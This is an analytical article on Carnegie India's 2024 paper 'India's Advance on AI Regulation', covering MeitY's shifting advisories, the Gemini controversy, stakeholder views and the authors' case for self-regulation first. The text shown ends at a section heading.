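# "India's Advance on AI Regulation" (Carnegie India, 2024): the paper, its argument and what followed

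## How India's government changed course on AI, 2022 to 2024

*India's Advance on AI Regulation* is a policy paper by the researchers Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu. Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published it on 21 November 2024. Mohanty and Sahu examine the state of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation in India and what should come next, drawing partly on seventeen anonymous interviews. Much of their assessment of the current state concerns how the government has "oscillated" since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly.

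### The law behind the dispute

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads technology regulation in India. Its main statute is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). By the ministry's count, 5.5 million Indians were online around the time of the Act, and 850 million were by 2023.

Much of the Act's practical effect is on "intermediaries", meaning anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service connected with that record. They include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks. Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post if it meets certain conditions. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour. Under the IT Rules of 2021, the company must tell users not to share the eleven kinds of content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), and must make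 reasonable efforts to keep such content off its service. The list includes obscene material, impersonation, misinformation, threats to the unity of India and anything that violates another law. After a court order or an official notice, the company has 36 hours to take the content down. MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a written reply to Parliament, explains that a company loses safe harbour and may face prosecution if it fails in these duties.

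It is unclear whether a chatbot is an intermediary, because it composes its own answers rather than carrying what users write, as a social network does. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the rules do not explicitly include AI models in the definition, which could lead to a court challenge. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the existing definitions were "being stretched too thin". Another lawyer, Tripathy (2024), treated ChatGPT as an intermediary in *Analysis* without further argument. MeitY did not amend the rules to settle the question before the Carnegie paper appeared.

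The ministry instead issued advisories, which are notices telling companies how it expects them to comply with existing law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that an advisory does not create a binding rule. But Tripathy observed that where an advisory restates a duty already in the IT Rules, a company that disregards the advisory may also break the rule, which the state can enforce. An advisory therefore has very little force where it adds to existing law. Most of the legal argument in March 2024 was about which clauses restated existing law and which added to it.

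Mohanty and Sahu distinguish three forms that AI regulation can take:

- **Self-regulation:** companies or whole industries agree on rules for themselves and follow them, for example through voluntary commitments or self-certification.
- **Co-regulation:** government helps to develop, endorse or implement the industry's standards, as with codes of practice.
- **Binding regulation:** the state imposes legal duties that it can enforce. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known case.

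India's advisories fit none of these well. They came from the state and carried reminders of criminal prosecution, yet by themselves they bound nobody.

### A blueprint and a denial, 2022 and 2023

In 2022 MeitY announced plans to replace the IT Act with a new Digital India Act, and it presented a blueprint at a consultation in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. In the slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), MeitY included the "definition and regulation" of "hi-risk AI systems" through a legal framework and institutional quality testing, and proposed a right against automated decision-making. It also listed AI as one of several types of intermediary that needed separate rules, and asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour "at all". If these ideas had become law, they would have amounted to binding regulation on a large scale.

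Four weeks later the government appeared to rule that out. On 5 April 2023 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. Vaishnaw acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and pointed to work on standards and good practice. Only days before, the head of the software company Zoho had urged the government to regulate AI immediately, Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reported.

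The two positions are compatible if read narrowly, because a government can decline to pass a law specifically on AI and still put a chapter on high-risk systems into a general digital statute. The government kept promising that chapter. At a second consultation, in Mumbai on 23 May, it said that the new Act would deal strictly with "high-risk AI" and that a first draft would be ready in early June, according to OrissaPOST's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023). No draft came, and two years after the slides, Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in the legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, could still cite only the presentation. Companies therefore knew that the ministry intended to regulate high-risk AI, but had no text from which to work out which systems it would count as high-risk.

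### The deepfake advisory of December 2023

The next step concerned content. On 26 December 2023 MeitY sent intermediaries an advisory on misinformation and deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. (Some law firms date it 23 December; the ministry's own later documents give the 26th.)

In February 2024, the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, told Parliament that MeitY had directed companies to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b), to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and to let victims report violations easily, for instance inside the app. It warned that companies that failed to comply would lose safe harbour. Nearly all of this restated duties the companies already had. The ministry treated a deepfake as misinformation "powered by AI", and the rules already prohibited misinformation. One demand went beyond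 the IT Rules, which require companies to tell users at least once a year that they can lose access for breaking the terms. MeitY now wanted companies to remind users of the prohibited content at every login.

### Gemini and the advisory of 1 March 2024

On 23 February 2024 a journalist complained on X about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini had said that critics accused him of policies some experts would call "fascist", and had given reasons including a crackdown on dissent, Scroll reported. It had been much more guarded when asked the same question about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Chandrasekhar, the minister, replied publicly the same day that the answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and also broke several provisions of the criminal code, according to Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's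 response on Modi* (2024).

The legal claim was bold, because Rule 3(1)(b) covers content that an intermediary's users share, and Gemini's answer was Google's own output. Political bias is also not among the eleven kinds of content the rule lists, and in the quoted post Chandrasekhar did not say which kind applied.

A week later, on 1 March, MeitY issued the advisory that caused the uproar, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). TechCrunch, whose reporters had seen a copy, said in *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* that the ministry had not published the text. The ministry told all intermediaries and platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. They were to comply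 immediately and report to the ministry within fifteen days.

Start-ups warned that the permission requirement could put them out of business before they had a working product, and that it would favour large firms that could afford to comply (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Others spoke of a new "license raj", a reference to the permit system that controlled Indian industry for decades after independence.

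The lawyers' objections were more specific and seem hard to answer. Tripathy noted that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for establishing that a model had been adequately tested. Even the most widely used models make errors, so "unreliable" could describe all of them. MeitY had not said what an applicant should submit or what procedure would follow. The IT Act also did not empower the ministry to license AI models, so Tripathy thought the clause was arguably an overreach. Under the distinction drawn earlier, the clause added to the law and therefore had little legal force.

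Ministers then tried to narrow the advisory in public statements. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it was meant for "significant" and large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. On 4 March Vaishnaw said that it applied only to significant social media intermediaries, which the IT Rules define as social networks with five million registered users in India. Taken literally, that would have exempted a company whose only product was a chatbot, however large. According to *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a note by the law firm JSA, both ministers confirmed that the advisory was not binding and presented compliance as a way for companies to avoid consumer lawsuits. Yet TechCrunch reported that Chandrasekhar also described the notice as "signalling that this is the future of regulation". In early March, a company could reasonably have concluded either that the requirement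 was optional or that it would soon be law.

### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory on the evening of 15 March, one day before the status reports fell due. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission, plus a label warning of possible errors | Label only | Permission gone, label stays |
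| Consent pop-up | Suggested as a way to warn users | Pop-up or an equivalent mechanism | Stays, looser |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | The same, plus content that breaches any other law in force | Stays, wider |
| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | The same | Stays |
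| Potential deepfakes and misinformation | Label or permanent metadata that can identify the tool used and the creator or first originator | Label or permanent metadata, which must also reveal who altered the content | Stays, altered |
| Notice to users | Terms of service must explain the consequences of unlawful content | The same | Stays |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | None | Gone |

The ministry no longer required companies to get permission before launch or submit a report afterwards, two duties that had given it direct power over them. It kept the other duties and broadened some of them. The labelling duty, for example, now also covered "further development on such models", in the wording that Nordot reproduced.

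Law firms disagree about how the 15 March advisory changed the metadata clause. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) says the clause was extended, so companies must be able to trace both the first originator of a deepfake and anyone who later changes it. The comparison table in Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *MeitY Advisory* lists the duty to trace the originator under 1 March and the duty to trace changes under 15 March, which suggests that the second replaced the first. But the firm's own commentary says the new text still covers the originator. If the duty to trace originators survived, MeitY was now asking it of every intermediary. The IT Rules impose it only on significant social media intermediaries, and even WhatsApp has had technical difficulty with it.

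The clause on bias has a similar weakness. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) notes that the ministry defined neither bias nor discrimination, and that Rule 3(1)(b) does not specifically list biased content. Tripathy doubted that anyone could comply in full, because bias can enter a model at any stage from design to deployment, and because many Indian languages assign a gender to nouns, which affects the output of models trained on them. The new text left out the ministers' assurances to start-ups. It was again addressed to all "intermediaries" and "platforms", though the IT Act does not define "platform".

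Nachiappan sees the reversal as evidence of a nimble government that puts the burden of responsible conduct back on companies and steps in as problems arise. That is fair about the permission requirement, a bad rule that MeitY abandoned in two weeks. It is less convincing about the rest, because the second text kept vague terms that Nachiappan criticises in the first, such as "platform" and "under-tested". The Internet Governance Project, writing before the reversal, saw an attempt to tighten control over foreign technology companies ahead of the general election. It noted that Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that also gave users false information, had attracted far less attention than Gemini. The timing and the survival of the clause on elections fit that reading, but neither proves the motive.

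### Who wanted the March advisory?

Mohanty and Sahu attribute the changes of course to differing views inside the government, and say MeitY itself favoured a "light touch". An official suggested to them that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence rather than being MeitY's own idea.

This account may be true, but it rests on one anonymous source. "India's Advance on AI Regulation" does not name the other agency or say where the official worked, and someone close to MeitY would have had a reason to shift the blame. Judging by the public record, the ministry was thoroughly involved. Its coordinator for cyber law signed the advisory, and its junior minister, who had accused Google of breaking the law a week earlier, defended it in public. AZB & Partners, relying on press reports, traced the recommendations to discussions within MeitY about the Digital India Act. There may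 still have been pressure from elsewhere, but the ministry's involvement makes it difficult to treat the advisory as imposed from outside.

### The position in November 2024

When the Carnegie paper appeared, the 15 March advisory was still in force and India had no AI law, nor a published draft of one. In July 2024 the government told Parliament, in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that it had set up an advisory group on an India-specific regulatory framework, with members from government, industry and universities. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science, chaired the group. MeitY had also convened a subcommittee that reported to the Adviser. The subcommittee had written a draft report on "AI Regulation", which the government did not publish until January 2025.

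MeitY was also considering amending the IT Act, according to Mohanty and Sahu, because this would take less time than passing a new statute such as the Digital India Act. In April 2023, Vaishnaw had told the Lok Sabha that no AI law was under consideration. On 11 December 2024, three weeks after the paper came out, the minister told the house that the government was now "open to the idea" of a law but that it would need a "lot of consensus", The Pioneer reported in *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024).

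## What government, industry and civil society wanted

Mohanty and Sahu based their account of Indian opinion on seventeen interviews with senior officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars who work on AI policy. They also drew on closed and public discussions over several months, and on published documents. They granted every interviewee anonymity because the discussions were sensitive and the interviewees were still working on these issues.

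Anonymous interviews can bring out opinions that people would hesitate to express under their own names, such as an executive's remark that the government does not trust large technology companies. But they are a poor way to measure how common an opinion is. The seventeen interviewees average fewer than six for each of the three groups, and Mohanty and Sahu do not say in the body of the paper how many came from each. They write of "many experts" and "multiple experts" without giving numbers, so a reader cannot check their finding of "broad agreement". The groups also overlap, because Mohanty and Sahu count lawyers as civil society, and a lawyer who advises technology companies may see regulation much as those clients do.

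The interviewers' own position also matters. Mohanty formerly led public policy for Google in India and, in a 2025 paper on self-regulation, disclosed consulting for organisations that could benefit from its findings. Mohanty interviewed more than a dozen people for that paper. The notes describe most of them by type, mainly as company and trade association executives, partners in law and consulting firms, and officials. None is described as an activist or an academic, and the passage on civil society's scepticism relies largely on published sources. The seventeen people interviewed for the Carnegie paper may have been a more balanced group, but confirming that would require a breakdown of who they were.

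### A divided government

A reasonable argument for MeitY's light touch was that a rule about language models burdens the students who use them as well as the fraudsters, while a rule about fraud reaches only the harmful use. One expert told Mohanty and Sahu that regulating AI was "like regulating operating systems", and a senior MeitY official had said publicly that the government was looking at AI's applications instead of the technology. The government also had a large stake in the industry's growth. In March 2024 it launched the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with an initial budget of 10,300 crore rupees ($1.3 billion) for computing power, models, datasets, skills and safety.

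Others in government wanted more action. An official helping to frame India's AI policy said that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks, though Mohanty and Sahu do not report what the official wanted it to do. The most developed argument for intervention came in a report by Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister, and two co-authors. Mohanty and Sahu describe that report as a call for "proactive regulatory intervention", which is fair, although the phrase does not appear in it.

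Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024), in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI behaves like a complex adaptive system, such as an ant colony, a city or a financial market, whose many parts interact and adapt to one another. Nobody can predict how such a system will behave by studying its parts separately, and a small change can have very large effects. In one of their examples, a second algorithm selects a facial recognition program's settings from billions of possibilities. If that algorithm develops in an unexpected way, the finished program may differ greatly from what its designers intended.

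If that is right, regulators cannot reliably sort AI systems by risk in advance, as the European Union does, because a system that looks harmless today may become dangerous when its use or capabilities change. Sanyal and colleagues also reject voluntary commitments, which nobody can enforce and which are unlikely to cover dangers that no one foresaw. They want the state to limit how far any failure can spread. It should require partitions between AI systems, like firebreaks in a forest, whatever their apparent risk. People should be able to override AI in critical infrastructure, and several authorised people should have to approve any high-risk action. Companies would face regular audits, report incidents in a standard form and know in advance who is liable. A specialist regulator would oversee all this and keep a national register of algorithms.

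Their model is the stock market, where the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises trading and automatic "circuit breakers" halt it when prices move too far. Sanyal also said that neither self-regulation nor bureaucratic control was likely to work for AI (DT Next, *Sebi-like regulatory model necessary for AI, says Sanjiv Sanyal*). He was still arguing for a similar regulator in July 2025 (Business Today, *‘SEBI for AI’*, 2025).

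The argument is most persuasive about closely connected systems, where a partition can contain a failure that nobody predicted. It is less persuasive as a case against classifying risk, since Sanyal and colleagues reserve extra checks for "high-risk actions" and in one passage propose sorting sectors and apps by risk level. The comparison with markets is also incomplete, because an exchange can halt trading based on an agreed index, and AI has no equivalent. A month after the report came out, the Mint column *CAS Regulations for AI* objected that the report overlooked many essential features of modern AI. It is also unclear how many officials shared Sanyal's view, and the report carries a notice that neither the council nor the government endorses its facts or opinions.

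### Companies wanted some rules, but no AI act

None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a standalone AI law. Most thought strict regulation would stifle innovation and prevent the IndiaAI Mission from meeting its goals. Some were more worried about haste, and one said that "urgency will create problematic regulation", a description that fits MeitY's short-lived permission requirement of March 2024.

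One technology policy executive saw no need for new rules, arguing that AI presents no novel risks. This view has some merit, since fraud and defamation are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. Mohanty and Sahu list several existing offences that could apply to someone who circulates a deepfake, including cheating by impersonation and harm to reputation. Other experts replied that some harms are new, giving the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then uses it to train AI models without the patient's knowledge. Yet Mohanty and Sahu also list the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 as covering the use of personal data to train AI without consent. The problem in the hospital example may therefore be detection more than a gap in the law, since patients cannot complain about a use they don't know about.

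Few in the industry went as far as that executive, and some large companies had publicly asked for regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said "there has never been an industry that has successfully regulated itself entirely". Microsoft's plan for India, *Governing AI*, was the most demanding of the corporate proposals. It called for new laws on highly capable foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The Northlines reported that developers would have to meet safety and security requirements, obtain a licence to deploy such a model for permitted uses, run it in a licensed data centre and monitor it afterwards. IBM asked governments to recognise co-regulation. Google wanted a "risk-based and proportionate approach" focused on particular uses, which several other companies also supported.

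Microsoft and Google disagreed about what to regulate. Microsoft's plan would require the developer of a powerful model to get a licence even if nobody had yet put the model to a risky use. Google wanted the rules to depend on the use, so a bank that let a model decide on loans would face more rules than a shop that used the same model to write advertisements. Microsoft's proposed licence resembles MeitY's permission requirement and could also favour large firms, but it would rest on a new law and cover only the most capable models.

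Mohanty and Sahu conclude that the industry as a whole favoured two levels of regulation. Companies would regulate themselves, and the government would add specific rules, guidelines or advisories for high-risk uses and for gaps in the law. This leaves open which uses count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much the companies were conceding.

### Civil society distrusted companies and the state

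Activists and scholars doubted the industry's motives. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. Others wanted women, gig workers and marginalised groups to have more say in the debate, because these groups are most likely to suffer when AI systems go wrong.

An activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI needed "immediate intervention" because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights. The activist wanted a review of public procurement guidelines and of facial recognition in public services. This is perhaps the strongest objection to relying on company promises, because people can't switch to another police force the way they can switch chatbots. It is also awkward for the government, which would be both the regulator and one of the users most in need of regulation.

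Most civil society interviewees did not want a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. One scholar thought such a law might lack the nuance that different settings require. Academics also worried that new rules could cut off their access to AI systems for research on subjects such as disaster management and cybersecurity. They still believed existing laws were ill-equipped for some new risks, and they wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm or violate fundamental rights.

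Lawyers disagreed about whether India needed a separate AI law. Some saw an unnecessary rush to draft legislation. They thought only a narrow range of issues called for new rules and preferred to apply existing laws. Others wanted a separate law to deal with unintended harms as the technology spread across India. Mohanty and Sahu do not say how many lawyers held each view. If several of the seventeen interviewees favoured a separate law, the agreement against a comprehensive law was much weaker than it sounds.

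### Would voluntary promises work?

Supporters of self-regulation argued that companies have commercial reasons to behave well. An executive told Mohanty and Sahu that voluntary commitments could help a company win valuable procurement contracts, and that start-ups could use them as "low-effort promises" to show that they were serious. Sceptics answered that self-regulation "doesn't do much to separate good actors from bad". The phrase "low-effort" lends the sceptics some support, because careless companies can make such promises as easily as careful ones, so buyers learn little from them.

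Mohanty later proposed making voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts, and conceded that self-regulation was unlikely to work without adequate incentives. Government buyers could enforce that condition if they checked whether suppliers met it. The commitments would then work partly because they were no longer wholly voluntary, and the condition would not affect companies that never sell to the government.

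Supporters of self-regulation also had precedents. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and the Indian Council of Medical Research had already proposed it for AI, though their proposals did not show that it works. Digital advertising was a better example, since Mohanty and Sahu report that India had used self-regulation successfully there, but they give no figures. The comparison with AI is limited, because competitors and customers can see a misleading advertisement and complain, while someone refused a loan by an algorithm usually cannot see how it treated other applicants. Mohanty acknowledged in 2025 that industry bodies in online gaming and streaming had run into difficulties with the government.

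Some executives were discouraged by a recent failure. They told Mohanty and Sahu that the industry's guidelines on generative AI had not worked because they were prescriptive and "too broad in scope". The executives probably meant the code that Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology industry, released in June 2023. According to Frontline, it set out obligations for researchers, developers and users. MediaNama (2023) had thought that it could serve as a framework while India had no specific AI law. For *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023*, Nasscom asked businesses to rate their own practices using nine questions based partly on the code. Such self-ratings can show only whether companies think they are following a code.

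Executives found the guidelines too prescriptive, while a scholar complained that voluntary commitments "merely outlined a set of principles". Few companies may sign a code detailed enough for an outsider to check. One badly designed code arguably does not discredit the method, and narrower codes for particular sectors might do better, but they could face the same problem.

One expert objected to voluntary commitments, arguing that people who stand to profit from AI should not decide its future, and some officials said that certain risks required binding rules. Supporters answered that voluntary commitments can exist alongside other kinds of regulation. Mohanty found that many civil society experts could accept this but wanted binding rules at the same time. Industry generally wanted to begin with voluntary commitments.

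Mohanty's later interviewees also disagreed about where to try self-regulation. Some would limit it to low-risk uses, where mistakes do less harm and companies can develop good practice before it extends to riskier ones. Others wanted to include high-risk uses, because companies' reputations are more at risk there and regulators would learn whether binding rules were necessary. Limiting it to low-risk uses seems better for the people affected, but would reveal little about whether self-regulation works in high-risk areas such as lending or policing.

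### What the groups agreed on, and what evidence could settle

Mohanty and Sahu list four points of broad agreement across the three groups:

- India does not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now.
- Existing regulations can address many of the risks.
- Some risks may require new regulations.
- The government should encourage self-regulation at this stage, with additional rules to protect consumers, especially in high-risk uses.

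The points on this list are loose enough for people with very different aims to accept. People who want one new rule and people who want twenty can both agree that "some" risks may need regulation. The list also refers to consumers, a term that does not obviously cover people subject to facial recognition by the state.

*India's AI Regulation Journey* (Sahu, 2025) summarized the agreement more firmly, as a consensus that India does not need "a new AI-specific law". It dropped the original qualifiers "comprehensive" and "at least for now". A short statute on automated lending would be compatible with the original wording, but not with the later one.

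The four disagreements are more informative. The table sets out what evidence could contribute to each.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The nature and novelty of AI risks | Records of harm in India, showing who suffers it and how often | Whether an old crime committed with a new tool is a new risk; dangers that have not yet occurred |
| How far current laws can deal with the risks | Court rulings, and a systematic test of existing laws against real cases | Whether the authorities will enforce the laws that apply |
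| Whether self-regulation is sufficient | Independent audits comparing companies that sign a code with similar ones that do not | How much remaining harm is acceptable |
| Which binding rules India needs, and when | Estimates of compliance costs and of the harm that delay would cause | Whether to risk regulating too early or too late |

The dispute over existing law is the easiest to resolve. One legal expert suggested that policymakers spend six to twelve months applying current laws to uses of AI, with the Department of Legal Affairs in charge. Indian courts had decided only a handful of cases on modern AI by then, mostly about imitations of public figures, so much of how existing law applied to AI was untested. Evidence about self-regulation would be harder to get, because outside auditors need access to company systems and a voluntary scheme gives them no right to it.

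Evidence is least useful for settling when to regulate. A company executive who thinks most harms are reversible can reasonably ask for proof of harm before accepting a new rule. Sanyal and colleagues expect some failures to be sudden and widespread, so in their view such proof would come too late.

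## The authors' case for self-regulation first

Mohanty and Sahu's answer to the problem of timing is to gather evidence while companies regulate themselves, and to add binding rules where the evidence shows a need. Put in order, their reasoning has six premises:

1. The state should regulate to correct a market failure, such as hidden information, costs that fall on outsiders, harm to consumers or abuse of market power.
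2. Risk means the probability and severity of harm, so officials must gather evidence of harm before they can rank the risks.
3. Existing laws already cover many of the harms that AI can cause.
4. New regulation is costly for companies and for the state.
5. The Indian state lacks the capacity to carry out new AI rules effectively.
6. Co-regulation, in which government helps to write or supervise an industry's rules, has failed in India.

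Mohanty and Sahu conclude that India should rely on self-regulation for at least six to twelve months, while the government acquires legal powers to intervene later. They call self-regulation "relatively efficient" but argue for it mainly by criticizing the alternatives, so their conclusion depends heavily on those criticisms.

### Market failure and evidence of harm

Mohanty and Sahu want the government to identify the market failure that any proposed rule would address. For example, they do not see why the state should intervene in contracts between creators and publishers, as the IT minister had suggested doing under a "new AI law".

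Mohanty and Sahu recommend that officials map every proposed intervention to a market failure. This is a useful discipline, but it works poorly for some harms. If the police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty facial recognition match, no market has failed. Mohanty and Sahu accept that regulation can also enforce principles such as fairness and privacy, and they count law enforcement among the high-risk uses of AI. But read literally, their recommendation would leave out much of the government's own use of AI, which one of their interviewees wanted the government to address immediately.

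The definition of risk comes from a group of scientists led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Mohanty and Sahu infer from it that officials need records of past harm to estimate future harm. That works for frequent harms such as deepfake fraud, but poorly for rare disasters and harms that victims never notice. According to News Arena India, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 MIT paper, raises a related objection that high standards of evidence fail to account for biases in how researchers study AI risks and in who gets to study them. Mohanty and Sahu could reply that they also ask for market studies and risk assessments, which can uncover hidden problems, though these would still reveal little about a disaster without precedent.

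### Five kinds of risk

Mohanty and Sahu found no credible classification of AI risks for India based on evidence of harm. They complain that a 2021 NITI Aayog report referred to "risks and considerations" without spelling out the risks. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India named six risks, including poor data and biased algorithms, but did not analyse them before proposing regulatory principles. The Telecom Engineering Centre, a government standards body, had drafted a risk assessment framework that dealt only with fairness.

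They drew up their own list of thirteen risks from the literature, ranging from harmful content to superintelligence. They then picked out five categories as the most relevant to regulation:

- **Malicious uses:** people create or spread harmful AI-generated content that violates legal rights or threatens public order.
- **Algorithmic discrimination:** a system treats some groups unfairly, often because of unreliable or unrepresentative data, and people lose money or opportunities.
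- **Transparency failures:** companies do not disclose how their systems make decisions or what data they trained them on.
- **Systemic risks:** critical sectors such as finance and healthcare depend on a few AI systems, so one failure can cause widespread disruption.
- **Loss of control:** people do not adequately oversee autonomous systems, with unintended consequences for public safety or national security.

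These categories are clearer than the official lists, but much of the evidence behind them is also foreign. Mohanty and Sahu illustrate discrimination with a lawsuit against Workday, an American software company. Their example of loss of control is a Spanish police algorithm that classed a woman as safe before her husband killed her. They offer the categories as a subject for further study, which is a fair answer if that study is carried out.

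Loss of control is on this list, yet Mohanty and Sahu also say that existential threats from artificial general intelligence need no regulation at this stage. The two are hard to separate, because they describe superintelligence as dangerous if AI's goals diverge from humanity's interests, which would be an extreme loss of control. The best reply is probably that a government can require human review of a police algorithm now, whereas it was much less clear in 2024 what an Indian rule on superintelligence should require.

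In a later paper on self-regulation, Mohanty gives a weaker reason, that the risks of superintelligence are unclear and there is no tangible evidence of harm. Mohanty also says there that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI will probably need binding rules, and does not require an attack to happen first.

### The three-way test

Once officials have identified a risk, Mohanty and Sahu would have them choose between three responses:

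- **No new rule:** existing law is adequate, there is no evidence of market failure, the need is not pressing, or another policy would work better, such as retraining people who lose their jobs.
- **A clarification or amendment:** existing law broadly covers the problem, but people need to know how it applies.
- **A new regulation:** a market failure or a threat to consumers requires legal rights or duties that do not yet exist.

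Suppose a fraudster circulates a deepfake video of a well-known businesswoman recommending an investment. Mohanty and Sahu list section 66D of the IT Act and section 319 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, as covering cheating by impersonation. Section 356 of the code covers harm to reputation. If the video were obscene, sections 67A and 67B of the IT Act could apply. A platform that failed to act on the video could lose its protection under section 79 of the same act.

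India therefore does not need a new offence for this fraud. But the law is unclear about the company that made the video tool, since it may not be an intermediary, so Mohanty and Sahu put deepfakes in the middle category. They want the government to update the IT Act's classification of companies to reflect the AI value chain, which runs from data suppliers and model developers to the businesses that deploy AI. Their proposal seems right, although clearer liability will not help a victim if the police cannot find the fraudster.

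Now suppose a company trains a recruitment tool on its past hiring decisions, and the tool ranks applicants from some groups lower. Mohanty and Sahu list four statutes that could apply:

- the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989, which protects members of listed castes and tribes
- the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016
- the Code on Wages, 2019
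- the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019

The protection is patchy. Solanki and Jain explain in *Discrimination and Harassment in India* (2025) that the disability act requires employers to publish an equal opportunity policy but that their duties beyond that are limited. The transgender act prohibits discrimination in employment. The 1989 act provides criminal penalties, which are an awkward remedy for a statistical pattern that nobody intended. The Code on Wages was meant to replace an older equal pay act, but Solanki and Jain still listed the older act as the law in July 2025.

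A Muslim applicant to a private company would find nothing on the list about religion. The Constitution's ban on religious discrimination in employment binds only public employers. Private-sector employees have no statutory remedy for discrimination on grounds such as religion or race, according to Khaitan & Co's *Workplace Discrimination in the Private Sector*. Solanki and Jain add that, apart from a ban on HIV testing, no legislation specifically addresses discrimination before employment begins, though some state laws protect women in recruitment. No specific legal framework holds employers accountable for algorithmic bias either, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence in Indian workplaces*. Chandak argues in *Continuing Discrimination in the times of technology* that India urgently needs laws to regulate it.

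Hiring bias thus needs new regulation, and Mohanty and Sahu do suggest new rights against algorithmic discrimination. Yet they also give hiring bias as an example of a harm to which existing laws apply. They could reply that they call their table of statutes "illustrative", and that existing laws can cover a harm in part. That resolves the contradiction but weakens their premise about existing law, because an "applicable" statute may protect only some of the victims.

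It also raises a problem with waiting for evidence, because rejected applicants would struggle to supply it. A duty to disclose the use of such tools and test them for bias would produce that evidence. Mohanty and Sahu say the government should consider new transparency duties, but they would introduce voluntary measures first.

A simpler weakness in Mohanty and Sahu's reliance on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 is that the government had not brought the act into force when they wrote. The act's duties take effect in phases up to 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

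### What would regulation cost?

Mohanty and Sahu found no estimate of what an AI law would cost Indian businesses, so they used a European one. They report that the European Commission put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, and they compare this with the size of the EU's economy.

The figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which outside researchers and consultants prepared for the Commission. It is their estimate of the cost to the global AI industry in 2025, assuming that the rules would apply to 10% of AI systems. For Europe alone, they estimated €726 million, or about €1.45 billion including the cost of certifying products. They assumed high AI investment in both European estimates.

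The European Commission's own estimate, in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), was lower still, at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) warn readers to treat the two documents as separate sources, partly because the Commission left out some categories of cost.

The mistake overstates the cost of regulation, but Mohanty and Sahu could have made a better case from the same study. Renda and colleagues calculated that a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set one up and bring a single regulated product to market. That could be prohibitive for an Indian start-up. The estimate also excludes outside legal advice and the income a company loses by launching late. But CEPS, the think tank that led the study, stresses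 in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main costs fall only on high-risk systems and are lower for companies that already follow good practice.

The European figures may also have limited relevance, because they show the cost of a comprehensive law, which most of the people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed did not want. A narrow duty, such as telling job applicants that software has screened them, would presumably cost far less.

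Some of the other burdens they describe are harder to measure. Executives spoke of the "psychological costs" of rules that let officials impose fines at their discretion, as under the Apprentices Act, 1961. Unclear or duplicate rules could also lead to more litigation. On the other side, Mohanty and Sahu mention the belief that the IT Act helped India's e-commerce industry grow by giving businesses clarity. They also admit that delaying regulation may deprive people of rights and freedoms that are difficult to quantify. They cite a government expectation that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's economy by 2025, but regulation would not eliminate all of that gain.

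### A weak state

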